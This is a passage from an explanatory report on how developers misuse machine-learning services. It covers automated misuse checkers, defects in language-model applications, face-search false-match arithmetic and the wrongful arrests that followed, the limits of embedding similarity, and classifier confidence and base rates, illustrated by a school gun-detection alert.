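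Survey respondents also chose from a list of reasons why misuses happen. They most often chose a lack of understanding of what the services can do (58%), followed by poor documentation and a lack of awareness of good practice (50% each). Fewer blamed poor code review (44%) or tight deadlines (34%). These are opinions about all 20 misuses together, so they don't show what led any particular developer to choose the wrong component.

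### Programs that check the code

Researchers have also built tools to catch misuses automatically, including one by Wan and colleagues for the sentiment mistake. It inspects an application's code without running it, finds each call to Google's service and follows the result from one function to the next. If it can't find code that uses both the score and the magnitude, it reports a bug. It flagged 360 of 975 applications (37%), close to the 39% that the researchers had found by hand in their smaller set. They checked 30 of the reports and found one false alarm. The tool would miss a program that uses both numbers in the wrong way.

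Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) built a broader tool, *MLmisFinder*, which covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft services and detects seven types of misuse. They tested it on 107 projects they had also checked by hand. Across all seven types, 96.7% of its reports were correct and it found 97% of the misuses. For misread output, all its reports were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the cases.

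When the same researchers ran the 2021 checker on 68 of these projects, only 17.3% of its reports were correct. This is hard to reconcile with one false alarm in 30. The checker relies on rules written for particular Google services, so it may work badly on other kinds of project. The 39% figure comes from a manual count, so it doesn't depend on the checker.

MLmisFinder reported misread output in only 1.5% of 817 projects. This doesn't mean that developers have learned to read sentiment scores, because the 1.5% is a share of all projects, including those with no such output to misread, while the 39% was a share of the applications that used the sentiment service. The tool also reported that almost all the projects failed to monitor whether incoming data had changed since training. It looks for monitoring code only in the project itself, so it would miss any monitoring that a team had set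 up elsewhere.

Neither checker detects a call to the wrong component. The fridge application's call to the image classifier is valid code, and nothing in it indicates that the user wants a list of every item. Wan and colleagues suggested looking for indirect signs, such as a program that requests every object in a picture but uses only one label. They also suggested swapping one service for the other and seeing whether the program works better.

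Keeper, the tool that found the second fault in Phoenix, comes closer because it runs the program. It works out which answers from the service would trigger each action, such as "fire" for the alarm, then searches the web for pictures matching that word and feeds them to the program. If fewer than 75% trigger the expected action, Keeper reports a failure and tries adding related labels. It found 74 failures of various kinds in 104 applications. Of the 42 that involved labels, it fixed 24 by adding one to three words. Extra labels weren't enough for the other 18, and in such cases Keeper advises the developer to consider another service or to prepare the input differently. But it has nothing to test in a program that just displays whatever labels it receives.

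### Software that corrects the call

A wrapper is a function that a developer calls in place of the cloud service. It prepares the input, calls the service and returns the result. Wan and colleagues wrote wrappers that shrink large pictures, split long texts, combine short ones and choose the faster version of a speech service where possible. A developer who uses these wrappers doesn't need to know, for example, that Amazon's service rejects pictures above 5 megabytes.

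A wrapper also applies its author's assumptions to every product that uses it. The image wrapper shrinks pictures to 640 by 480 pixels because the accuracy of Google's image classifier stopped improving above that size in a test with 100 pictures from four categories, including dogs and wardrobes. The test measured labels for the whole picture. A small flame in the corner of a large photo might cover only a few pixels after shrinking. The researchers did not test this case, so anyone building a fire detector should test it before adopting the wrapper.

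SmartGear, the tool presented in the 2023 study, corrects answers while the application is running. If the service returns "vehicle" and Flood-Depths cannot use that label, SmartGear looks it up in a database of related concepts and can replace it with one that the program recognises. It also compares answers for similar inputs, such as neighbouring video frames, to catch objects that the service missed. In 65 applications, SmartGear raised the share of correct runs from 84% to 95%. *Automatic and Efficient Customization of Neural Networks for ML Applications* (2023) describes ChameleonAPI, which customises the model behind the service to suit the decisions each application makes.

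All these tools can make a product safer without teaching its developer anything. That helps a team with no time to study the manuals, but the tools protect only the programs they are used on. The developer of Flood-Depths could install SmartGear, never learn that the service sometimes calls a car a "vehicle", and write the same short list of labels in the next program.

### Applications built on language models

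A developer building the fridge application today could send the photo to a generative model and ask it to list the food. This avoids choosing between two similar services, but developers can still use a language model for a task that needs a different component.

*Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 open-source applications that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes answers from documents fetched by search. It found 546 defects, and 77% of the applications had more than three types of defect. Users had reported 320 of the defects, which suggests that the developers' tests had often missed them.

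Some of these defects came from a missing component. PDF-ChatBot answers questions about documents, but its language model could not read scanned pages or handwriting and treated such files as empty. The application needed a text-recognition service to extract the text first. ChatIQ, a workplace chatbot, invented answers about local food and said that an inland city produced seafood. Shao and colleagues point out that developers may blame the model for such answers, although the application could have looked up the facts in documents or on the web.

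Like the older ones, automatic checkers for this kind of software don't check whether a language model is the right component for the job. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for nine poor coding practices and found at least one in 73.5% of 692 systems. Some of these practices, such as not specifying which version of a model the program uses, can cause real trouble, but all nine concern how the code calls a language model.

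## Similarity scores read as proof of identity or relevance

A team can pick the right component for a task and still misread its output. Police trying to identify a face in a video need a matching system, and so does a help desk looking for the manual page closest to a customer's question. Both get back a ranked list with scores. The top result is only the closest item in the collection, and it may be the wrong person or a useless page.

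### How a face search produces a name

The matcher at Mr Novak's door compared one photograph with one portrait, whereas a police search compares one photograph (the probe) with every face in a database (the gallery). The software converts the probe into an embedding, measures how close it is to each stored embedding, and sorts the gallery from most to least similar. The operator may then see only the faces that meet a threshold, such as a score of 95, or a fixed number of faces, such as the top 20.

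A search that returns a fixed number of results, with no minimum score, always returns candidates. Suppose the police gallery has no picture of the man on the video. The strangers in it might score 41, 38, 22 and so on, and the operator would see the one with 41 at the top. That stranger is the closest match in the gallery, but may not be a close match.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, sued on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman whom police arrested after a face search. Its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) notes that if the suspect is not in the database, every candidate the search returns is the wrong person. Even if he is in the database, all but one of the candidates are innocent.

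Large galleries rarely produce a low top score, which would at least be a warning. The more strangers the software compares with the probe, the closer the best match is likely to be. A score of 93 is therefore much stronger evidence when a man says he is Mr Novak and the software checks him only against Mr Novak's photo than when it is the highest score among several million faces.

### The arithmetic of false matches

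Let f be the chance that a comparison between two different people scores above the threshold. The chance that one stranger in the gallery does not match the probe is 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of N strangers matches is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

With f at one in a million and N at one million, P is about 63%. The average number of false matches per search is N × f, which here is one, though some searches produce none and others produce two or three.

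| Faces in the gallery | P if f is one in a million | P if f is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 38,500,000 | almost 100% | 3.8% |

The last row uses the size of a real gallery, that of FACES, a face search system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida. According to the ACLU, FACES held more than 38.5 million mugshots and driver's licence photographs in 2022. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of that gallery would return about 38.5 false matches on average.

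The formula assumes that f is the same for every comparison and that false matches are independent of one another, but neither is quite true. A gallery may contain brothers or several pictures of the same man, and a blurred probe may resemble many faces at once, so false matches tend to cluster. For a given average f, clustering makes searches with at least one false match somewhat less common than the formula predicts, but each of those searches produces more false matches on average.

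The error rate also varies between demographic groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for some groups than for others. If the false match rate f is ten times higher for people who look like the suspect, a search of a million such faces will almost certainly return at least one wrong person.

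### Checking a claim and searching a crowd

One-to-one verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be, while one-to-many search looks for an unknown person in a gallery. NIST tests them separately. For verification, it often reports how many genuine matches an algorithm misses when the threshold allows one false match per million comparisons. For searches of a gallery of 1.6 million people, it has ranked algorithms at a much stricter threshold, at which 0.3% of searches for someone who is absent return a false match.

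By the formula, keeping P at 0.3% with 1.6 million faces requires an f of about one in 530 million. An integrator who searches a gallery of this size using a threshold that works well at a passport gate would allow about 500 times too many false matches.

NIST also ranks algorithms with no threshold, because investigators often work without one and look through the candidates themselves. In tests that NIST published in 2018, drawing on 26.6 million photographs, the best algorithm failed to find the right person in only 0.2% of searches for people who were in the gallery. A police chief who reads this result as "99.8% accurate" could easily assume that 99.8% of the names his officers receive are correct, but that share also depends on the base rate, which is how often the culprit is in the gallery.

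### The dispute over Amazon's default

In July 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition service to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. It left the similarity threshold at Amazon's default of 80. The service matched 28 members of Congress with photographs of other people.

Amazon replied that a threshold of 80 was suitable for recognising everyday objects but not for identifying individuals. A spokesperson said the company advised police to use at least 95, and a later company blog post gave the figure as 99. Amazon ran its own version of the test with more than 850,000 faces and a threshold of 99, and reported no false matches.

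The two results are compatible. Twenty-eight wrong answers in 535 searches is about 5%, or one false match per 465,000 comparisons by the formula above. An engineer who saw only the per-comparison rate might think the default threshold was already strict. Amazon's retest suggests that raising the threshold greatly reduces false matches, although the faces in its gallery came from a different source. A stricter threshold also makes the service miss more of the people it should find, which this kind of test doesn't measure.

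In its test, the ACLU deliberately kept Amazon's default threshold, as a busy customer might. At least one police customer, the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it neither set nor used a threshold. Its investigators saw the five closest faces. Amazon's advice to use a threshold of 99 could not have helped the investigators unless they changed how the search worked.

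### A "93% match" in Jacksonville Beach

Dillon's case shows how successive readers can interpret the same score differently. The following account comes from the ACLU, and the police have not yet answered it at trial.

In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. A police officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance footage as it played on a computer screen. The man's face was turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. Scott O'Connell, the officer in charge of the case, sent images to neighbouring forces, and James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran them through a face search.

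The ACLU's account of the search does not mention anyone setting a threshold. Walters emailed O'Connell, who wrote in his notes that the photos had revealed a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The ACLU believes Walters did not tell him how many other candidates the search had returned or what they had scored. Without those figures, O'Connell could not know whether Dillon's score stood out or several other candidates had scored about as high.

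O'Connell apparently took the score to mean that Dillon was the man he was looking for. He phoned Dillon and, according to Dillon, said twice that he was convinced of this. Dillon replied that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. O'Connell also asked for a search of licence plate cameras, which found no trace of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime.

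The warrant application repeated the 93% figure, and a judge signed the warrant in August 2024. She had even less information for assessing the figure than O'Connell did because, according to the ACLU, the application did not mention the poor quality of the pictures, the licence plate search or Dillon's denial. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) reports that his record has been wiped.

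As at Mr Novak's door, the 93% was not the probability of a match, as the ACLU also points out in its complaint. Vendors choose their own scales, and some run to 1,000. If O'Connell had received the same result as "930 points", he might have asked what the number meant. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office uses FACES, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. If Walters searched the FACES gallery, and if only one stranger in a million would score 93 or more against the probe, more than 30 innocent people besides Dillon would have scored that high.

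### How a candidate becomes a suspect

Other people have come forward in the same city. Jalil Richardson, a father of ten from Charlotte, North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft that investigators later decided he had not committed, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. A later report from the same station, *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026), puts his time in jail at more than 50 days. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a third case, a 38-year-old man she calls Nick. He lost $45,000, and a court temporarily separated him from his daughter.

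*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes these arrests to officers who treated a list of candidates as probable cause, the level of evidence US law requires for an arrest. The habit may go back to at least 2015, when, according to the ACLU, a search of FACES for a man who had sold fifty dollars' worth of crack cocaine returned Willie Allen Lynch with a low score. An analyst still sent detectives Lynch's photograph and criminal history, identifying him as the likely culprit. Lynch has always said the match was false.

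The record of a match may omit the score altogether. In 2020 an investigator at SunTrust, an American bank, wrote to a Maryland detective about a woman who had withdrawn money from a customer's account. According to his memo, which the ACLU (2026) quotes in a letter about the case, an alert had "suggested, using facial recognition software, Kimberlee Williams as the suspect". He wrote in the next sentence that a comparison of arrest photos with the bank's footage "resulted in the identification of Williams". The detective received a name and the word "identification", but the memo's account includes no score that he could have questioned. In 2021, at the request of the Maryland police, officers arrested Williams in Oklahoma, where she lived.

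US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, at gunpoint on 14 July 2025, as WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026) reports. Somebody had used a fake military ID to take thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota, and police in Fargo treated a face search result as an identification. According to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, the charging documents state that police used the software to identify Lipps as the woman on the surveillance videos.

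Lipps had never been to North Dakota, and her bank records showed she was in Tennessee. According to A&E, she had spent five months in jail by the time a detective discussed the records with her, and she says she was free after five minutes of conversation. Fargo's interim police chief conceded that the initial investigation "could have been more complete", and the department has since adopted a formal policy on face recognition.

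Not every officer in these cases misunderstood the technology. Jason Killinger is suing over his arrest in Reno, Nevada. According to his complaint, as reported in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the arresting officer testified that an arrest based on a face match needed corroboration and that he had none.

The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false face match. We can't calculate an error rate from that number, because nobody has published how many searches police run or how many lead to the right person. The count is also probably too low. Lipps had bank records that placed her in another state, but an innocent person who lives near the crime and was home alone at the time would find it much harder to prove the match wrong.

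### When a witness agrees with the software

Detectives who know that a match is only a lead look for other evidence, often by showing a witness a set of photographs. In Dillon's case, the restaurant's manager looked at six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about his. O'Connell now seemed to have two independent pieces of evidence.

The ACLU argues that he had only one. The software had picked Dillon out of a huge gallery because his face resembled the suspect's, and the police then chose the other five men because they resembled Dillon. Dillon was therefore almost bound to look the most like the suspect, guilty or not, and a witness with an honest memory of the suspect would tend to choose him. By the ACLU's count, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from photographs in more than half of the 15 known cases.

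Courts have begun to decide how much weight a face recognition match carries as evidence, and a lineup can affect the outcome. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, over an arrest for cheque fraud. The judge held that the US constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. Osorio had shown that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque.

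ID Tech's account gives neither a score nor a threshold. It describes Kilmer as the person who read the result, and Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied on that result alone to identify the suspect. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The ruling allows the case to go ahead but doesn't settle what he did or believed.

A federal judge in Detroit had reached the opposite result in August 2025. Police had put Porcha Woodruff's photograph in a lineup after a face search, and a carjacking victim picked her. The judge found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

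The two rulings are legally consistent, since Woodruff's arrest had some corroboration and Osorio's allegedly had none. But if the ACLU is right about lineups, the corroboration in Woodruff's case added much less than it appeared to. Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a face match followed by a lineup. Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the suspect's appearance, such as a phone record, a payment or a licence plate.

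### Similar texts

Developers use the same mathematics to search text. For example, a model converts each page of a help desk's manual into an embedding, and the system returns the pages whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the embedding of the customer's question. Many products then pass those pages to a language model, which writes the answer. Developers often call the score "relevance", but a page can be very similar to a question without answering it.

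Two sentences can get a high similarity score even when one negates the other. A crude way to turn a sentence into numbers is to count how often each word appears in it. "The patient has a fever" and "The patient has no fever" share four of their five words, so the cosine similarity of their word counts is 0.8. "She is running a high temperature" means nearly the same thing as the first sentence but shares only the word "a" with it, so the two score 0.18.

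Modern embedding models are much better than this at recognising paraphrases. But they learn largely from which texts belong together, and a sentence about fevers and its negation appear in the same kinds of document, surrounded by the same words. Adding "no" may change the embedding only slightly, even though it reverses what a nurse should do.

In *NevIR*, Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2024) tested search models on pairs of documents that differed only in a negation, with one question written to suit each document. A model passed if it ranked the right document first for both questions, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Most of the models did about as well as guessing, or worse. Models that read the question and the document together did better than those that compared separate embeddings of the two.

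If a hospital searches its notes for "patients with no history of seizures", the top results could be patients who have had several. Their notes would all have high similarity scores because they are about seizures.

### What the cosine measures

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two embeddings, not their lengths. Whether that angle means anything depends on how the model was trained. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) that cosine similarity can be arbitrary for some models.

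One study examined simple recommendation models, which give each user and each film a list of numbers. To predict how much a user will like a film, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If two films have the lists (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user has the list (1, 2), the predictions are 3 and −1, so the user should like the first film and dislike the second. The cosine similarity between the two films' lists is 0, which suggests that the films have nothing in common.

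Multiplying the first entry of each film's list by 10 and dividing the first entry of the user's list by 10 changes the films to (10, 1) and (10, −1) and the user to (0.1, 2). The predictions are still 3 and −1, but the cosine between the films rises from 0 to 0.98. Under one common training method, nothing in the data favours the first version over the second. Steck and colleagues found that such a model could even produce cosines in which each item was similar only to itself.

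Another common training method produced fixed cosines, though these were not necessarily the best measure of similarity. The researchers proved their results for simple linear models. Developers of text search models usually train them with the cosine itself as the target, which leaves the cosines much less free to vary. The warning applies most directly to an integrator who takes embeddings from a model built for another purpose, such as predicting clicks, and compares them by cosine because that is standard practice.

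### The limits of one list of numbers

Even a well-trained embedding model can't represent every pattern of relevance. Suppose each document's embedding is a single number, and documents A, B and C lie in that order along a line. A search for the two nearest documents can return A and B, or B and C, but never A and C, because B is always closer to the query than one of them. If a customer's question needs exactly A and C, more training won't help unless it changes the order of the documents.

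Longer embeddings allow more combinations of documents, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly as documents are added. 46 documents form 1,035 pairs, and 50,000 form about 1.25 billion. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that no fixed embedding length can correctly rank every set of questions and documents.

They also built a test in very simple language. Each of its 50,000 short documents lists things a person likes, and each question, such as "Who likes quokkas?", has two correct documents. Leading embedding models found less than 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while an old method that matches keywords did far better. In a version with only 46 documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that could read all of them at once, answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

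Weller and colleagues designed the test to demand an unusual number of combinations, and searches of an ordinary manual may never require most of them. But a developer could not have predicted the failure by reading the questions, which are very easy. Someone who sees an embedding search miss an obvious document may conclude that the document isn't there, much as O'Connell concluded that his suspect was present.

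### Answers reused for similar questions

Some products act on a text similarity score without showing anyone the result. A semantic cache, for example, saves money by storing each customer's question with the language model's answer. When a new question arrives, the cache finds the closest stored one. If the similarity is above a threshold, the cache gives the customer the old answer and doesn't send the new question to the language model.

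This works well for "How do I reset my password?" and "I forgot my password, what now?" but badly for "Is the clinic open on Saturday?" and "Is the clinic open on Sunday?", which are closer in wording but may have different answers. The customer can't tell that the answer was written for somebody else.

In *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024), Regmi and Pun tested such a system on several kinds of customer question. The cache answered between 61.6% and 68.8% of them, and more than 97% of the reused answers suited the new question. That may be an acceptable trade-off for a shop's help page. But at 100,000 questions a day, with 65% answered from the cache, a 3% error rate would give nearly 2,000 customers a day the answer to a different question.

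Raising the threshold reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. *vCache* (Schroeder et al., 2025) found that correct and incorrect reuses of stored answers had overlapping similarity scores, so no single threshold could separate them. Its system instead learns a separate rule for each stored question, and the developer sets a maximum error rate. Choosing that rate requires the developer to think about wrong answers, which are easy to overlook when setting a similarity threshold because 0.8 can look safe if read as "80% the same".

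The false-match formula applies here too, with stored questions in place of faces. Suppose a stored question with a different answer has a one in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. About 1% of new questions would then have at least one false match in a cache of 1,000 questions, and about 63% would in a cache of 100,000. The actual error rate should be lower, because a full cache is also more likely to contain a true paraphrase that scores higher than the false match. But a team that tests its threshold in the first week, when the cache is nearly empty, will see few of the errors that appear as the cache fills. The team therefore needs to keep checking samples of reused answers by hand.

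## Classifier labels and confidence scores read as facts

An officer who doubts a similarity score can compare the two photographs, but a classifier returns only a label and a confidence score, such as "gun, 0.94", which looks like a finding. Someone who reads it that way may assume that the score is the probability that the label is correct, that the classifier would have flagged an object it wasn't trained to recognize, and that it works as well on the camera in use as it did in tests.

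### From raw scores to a label

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures of hand-held objects into three categories: gun, phone and umbrella. A common way to convert its raw scores z into confidence scores is softmax, which makes the results add up to 1:

confidence in category i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The middle columns of the table show the result for one picture. The program compares the score of the top label, "gun", with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, it raises an alert.

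| Category | Raw score | Confidence with three categories | Confidence with "snack bag" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 4 | 93.6% | 26.4% |
| Phone | 1 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Umbrella | 0 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Snack bag | 5 | not on the list | 71.8% |

Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. If a picture resembled none of the three categories and its raw scores were −6, −9 and −10, the output would still be "gun, 0.94". The developer might have recognized from the low raw scores that the object was unfamiliar, but softmax removes that information.

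### Objects missing from the list

The last column shows the result if the same picture is of a snack bag and the list includes "snack bag". The raw score for "gun" is still 4, but the confidence falls from 94% to 26%. (A real team would have to retrain the model to add a category, which could change the other raw scores.) The original 94% meant that "gun" fitted much better than "phone" or "umbrella", the only alternatives.

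A developer can add an "other" category and train the classifier on pictures of miscellaneous objects. This helps with objects that resemble those in the pictures, but a crumpled foil bag may not resemble any of them.

General labelling services usually score each label separately, so every score can be low and the service can return an empty list. An empty list is the closest they come to reporting an unknown object, but they don't always return one. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) tested the image-labelling services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Given a white one-pixel image, one of the services, which the paper doesn't identify, returned labels including "microwave oven", "text", "sky", "white" and "black", with confidence scores between 51% and 95%.

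Each vendor also has its own list of labels. For one photo, the services' top labels were "carrot", "indoor" and "spoon". All three services agreed on the top label for less than 5% of the images in each of the study's three collections, although the researchers counted "car" and "automobile" as a disagreement. Service C often gave several labels the same top score. For a cup of hot chocolate, it returned seven labels at 98.49%, including "dessert", "drink" and "food", so a program that uses only the first would be choosing arbitrarily.

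### Measuring calibration

To check whether a classifier is calibrated, a team needs pictures for which it already knows the right answers. It groups the classifier's answers by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were right. Here is an invented result for 1,000 pictures:

| Confidence range | Pictures | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
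| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 96% | 84% | 12 points |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of pictures in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 12, or 10 points. The average doesn't show that the gap is widest in the highest-confidence group, where a program with a threshold of 0.9 acts without human review.

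Calibration describes groups of answers and can't show whether any single answer is right. All three services in the 2019 study labelled one picture "food", with confidence scores of about 95%, 84% and 41%. Each service could in principle be calibrated despite the different scores. But a threshold of 80% would accept the label from two of them and reject it from the third, so a team that changes vendors has to choose a new threshold.

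*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that large image classifiers of the time were much more overconfident than a small network from the 1990s. A simple correction, temperature scaling, removed most of the calibration error. It divides all the raw scores by one number, chosen using labelled examples, before the softmax step. Dividing the raw scores in the first example by 2 lowers the confidence in "gun" from 94% to 74% without changing the top label.

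*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that some newer classifiers were well calibrated without any correction. However, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) had shown that calibration tends to get worse as images differ more from the training data, even after temperature scaling. An integrator therefore needs to measure calibration on images from the cameras the product will use.

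### Accuracy in a new setting

Accuracy can also vary greatly between settings that seem similar. For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues sent standard test data to commercial AI services between 2020 and 2022 and stored about 1.76 million answers. Two of the datasets contain recordings of people saying single digits. In March 2020, Google's speech service correctly identified 88.5% of the recordings in one dataset and 30.1% in the other. A developer who had tested the service only on the first dataset would have had no reason to expect the second result.

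The same study tested a sentiment service from the Chinese company Baidu. The service correctly labeled 89% and 92% of the texts in two Chinese collections as positive or negative, but only about 52% in each of two English collections, which is little better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Rare errors are especially hard to measure before launch. If a detector raises no false alarm in n harmless scenes, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A team would need 3,000 harmless scenes without an alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and three million to show that it is below one in a million. The scenes also have to be independent, so thousands of frames of the same empty corridor cannot be counted as thousands of scenes.

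### When almost every scene is harmless

Even a detector whose error rates stay the same can produce mostly false alerts in a new setting, because of the base rate. Suppose a weapon detector catches 99% of weapons and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless scenes, and one scene in a million contains a weapon. A billion scenes would then contain 1,000 weapons, of which the detector would catch 990. It would also raise about 999,999 false alarms among the harmless scenes. The share of alerts that are real is

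990 / (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.1%

or about one in a thousand. The detector is still right about 99.9% of all scenes, but a broken one that never raised an alert would be right about 99.9999% of them, like the classifier that labelled every factory machine healthy.

| Scenes that contain a weapon | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

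A vendor that tests a detector on equal numbers of weapon and harmless pictures could truthfully report that 99.9% of its alerts were correct. In a school, where weapons are rare, almost all of the same detector's alerts would be false. For example, 7,000 cameras that each supplied one scene a minute would produce about ten million scenes a day, and therefore about 10,000 false alerts. One weapon per million scenes would mean ten scenes with a weapon each day, which is surely too many for a school district, so the real share of correct alerts would be even lower.

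The meaning of a confidence score also depends on the base rate. Suppose a score of 0.9 is calibrated on a test set in which half the pictures show guns, so that among pictures with that score, nine show a gun for every one that doesn't. If pictures without guns outnumber pictures with guns by a million to one in deployment, and both kinds otherwise look as they did in the test, the same score corresponds to nine pictures with guns for every million without.

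### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. Omnilert, a system that searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged the Doritos bag as a gun. Police arrived 19 minutes later. According to the boys' lawsuit, as described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), several officers had their guns drawn, and police handcuffed and searched all four boys. They found no weapon, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

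By then, school and police officials had already cancelled the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline, and the table adds what Omnilert's staff did.

| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Reviewed the software's detection and forwarded it |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
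| 7:17 pm | The school's principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer to arrive | Responded to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The software responded to how the scene looked. A report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, according to the local news outlet The Banner. He was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. A company spokesperson also mentioned the lighting on the bag. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that, according to the boys' lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present.

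The district's record suggests an alert was very unlikely to mean a real emergency. According to Matthews, the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures apply to the same period, 10,000 detections would lead to about 400 alerts and fewer than four calls. These figures cover alerts in general, so alerts with a score of 90% may have been right more often.

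According to the lawsuit, more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. As Matthews points out, the inspector general's figures don't quite show this, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also don't mean that the software misjudges 99% of what it examines, since most harmless scenes never trigger an alert.

A system whose alerts are usually wrong can still be useful if everyone treats them as requests to check. Baltimore County Public Schools officially interpreted the alerts this way, explaining that trained safety staff validate or cancel each one and that other employees receive notifications only "for awareness purposes". The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program had done what it was supposed to do, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. Omnilert has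 also said that its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for people to review.

The principal treated the alert as a current threat. She opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation, which came as a separate text. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

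So the case is weaker evidence of a misread confidence score than it first appears. In the inspector general's account, the principal's mistake involved a picture and a missed message, and nothing suggests that she relied on the 90%. She may have looked at the picture and believed she saw a gun. Even a principal who understood classifiers perfectly could have made the same decision if she thought the alert was still active.

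The officers who drove to the school had even less information. The report of a suspicious person with a weapon did not mention a classifier, a score or a cancellation. When the officers looked at the picture at the school, several thought it looked more like a bag than a gun. But they had already searched the boys and found no gun, so we can't know how they would have interpreted the picture before the search.

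The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts (15 received this one) and that staff view them in Omnilert's app rather than in text messages. *Omnilert*, a web page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the boys, recommends recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. Both changes would help people responding to an alert judge how much to trust it, though they would not make the classifier more accurate.

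Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts, but the system would miss more guns. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. An injured student alleges that the system was running but failed to detect the gunman's pistol, and that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting and distance limit detection. No court has yet determined whether these allegations are true.

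### Services that change without notice

A threshold can also stop working when the vendor changes the model behind the service. The service still returns valid answers, so nothing alerts the team to the change.

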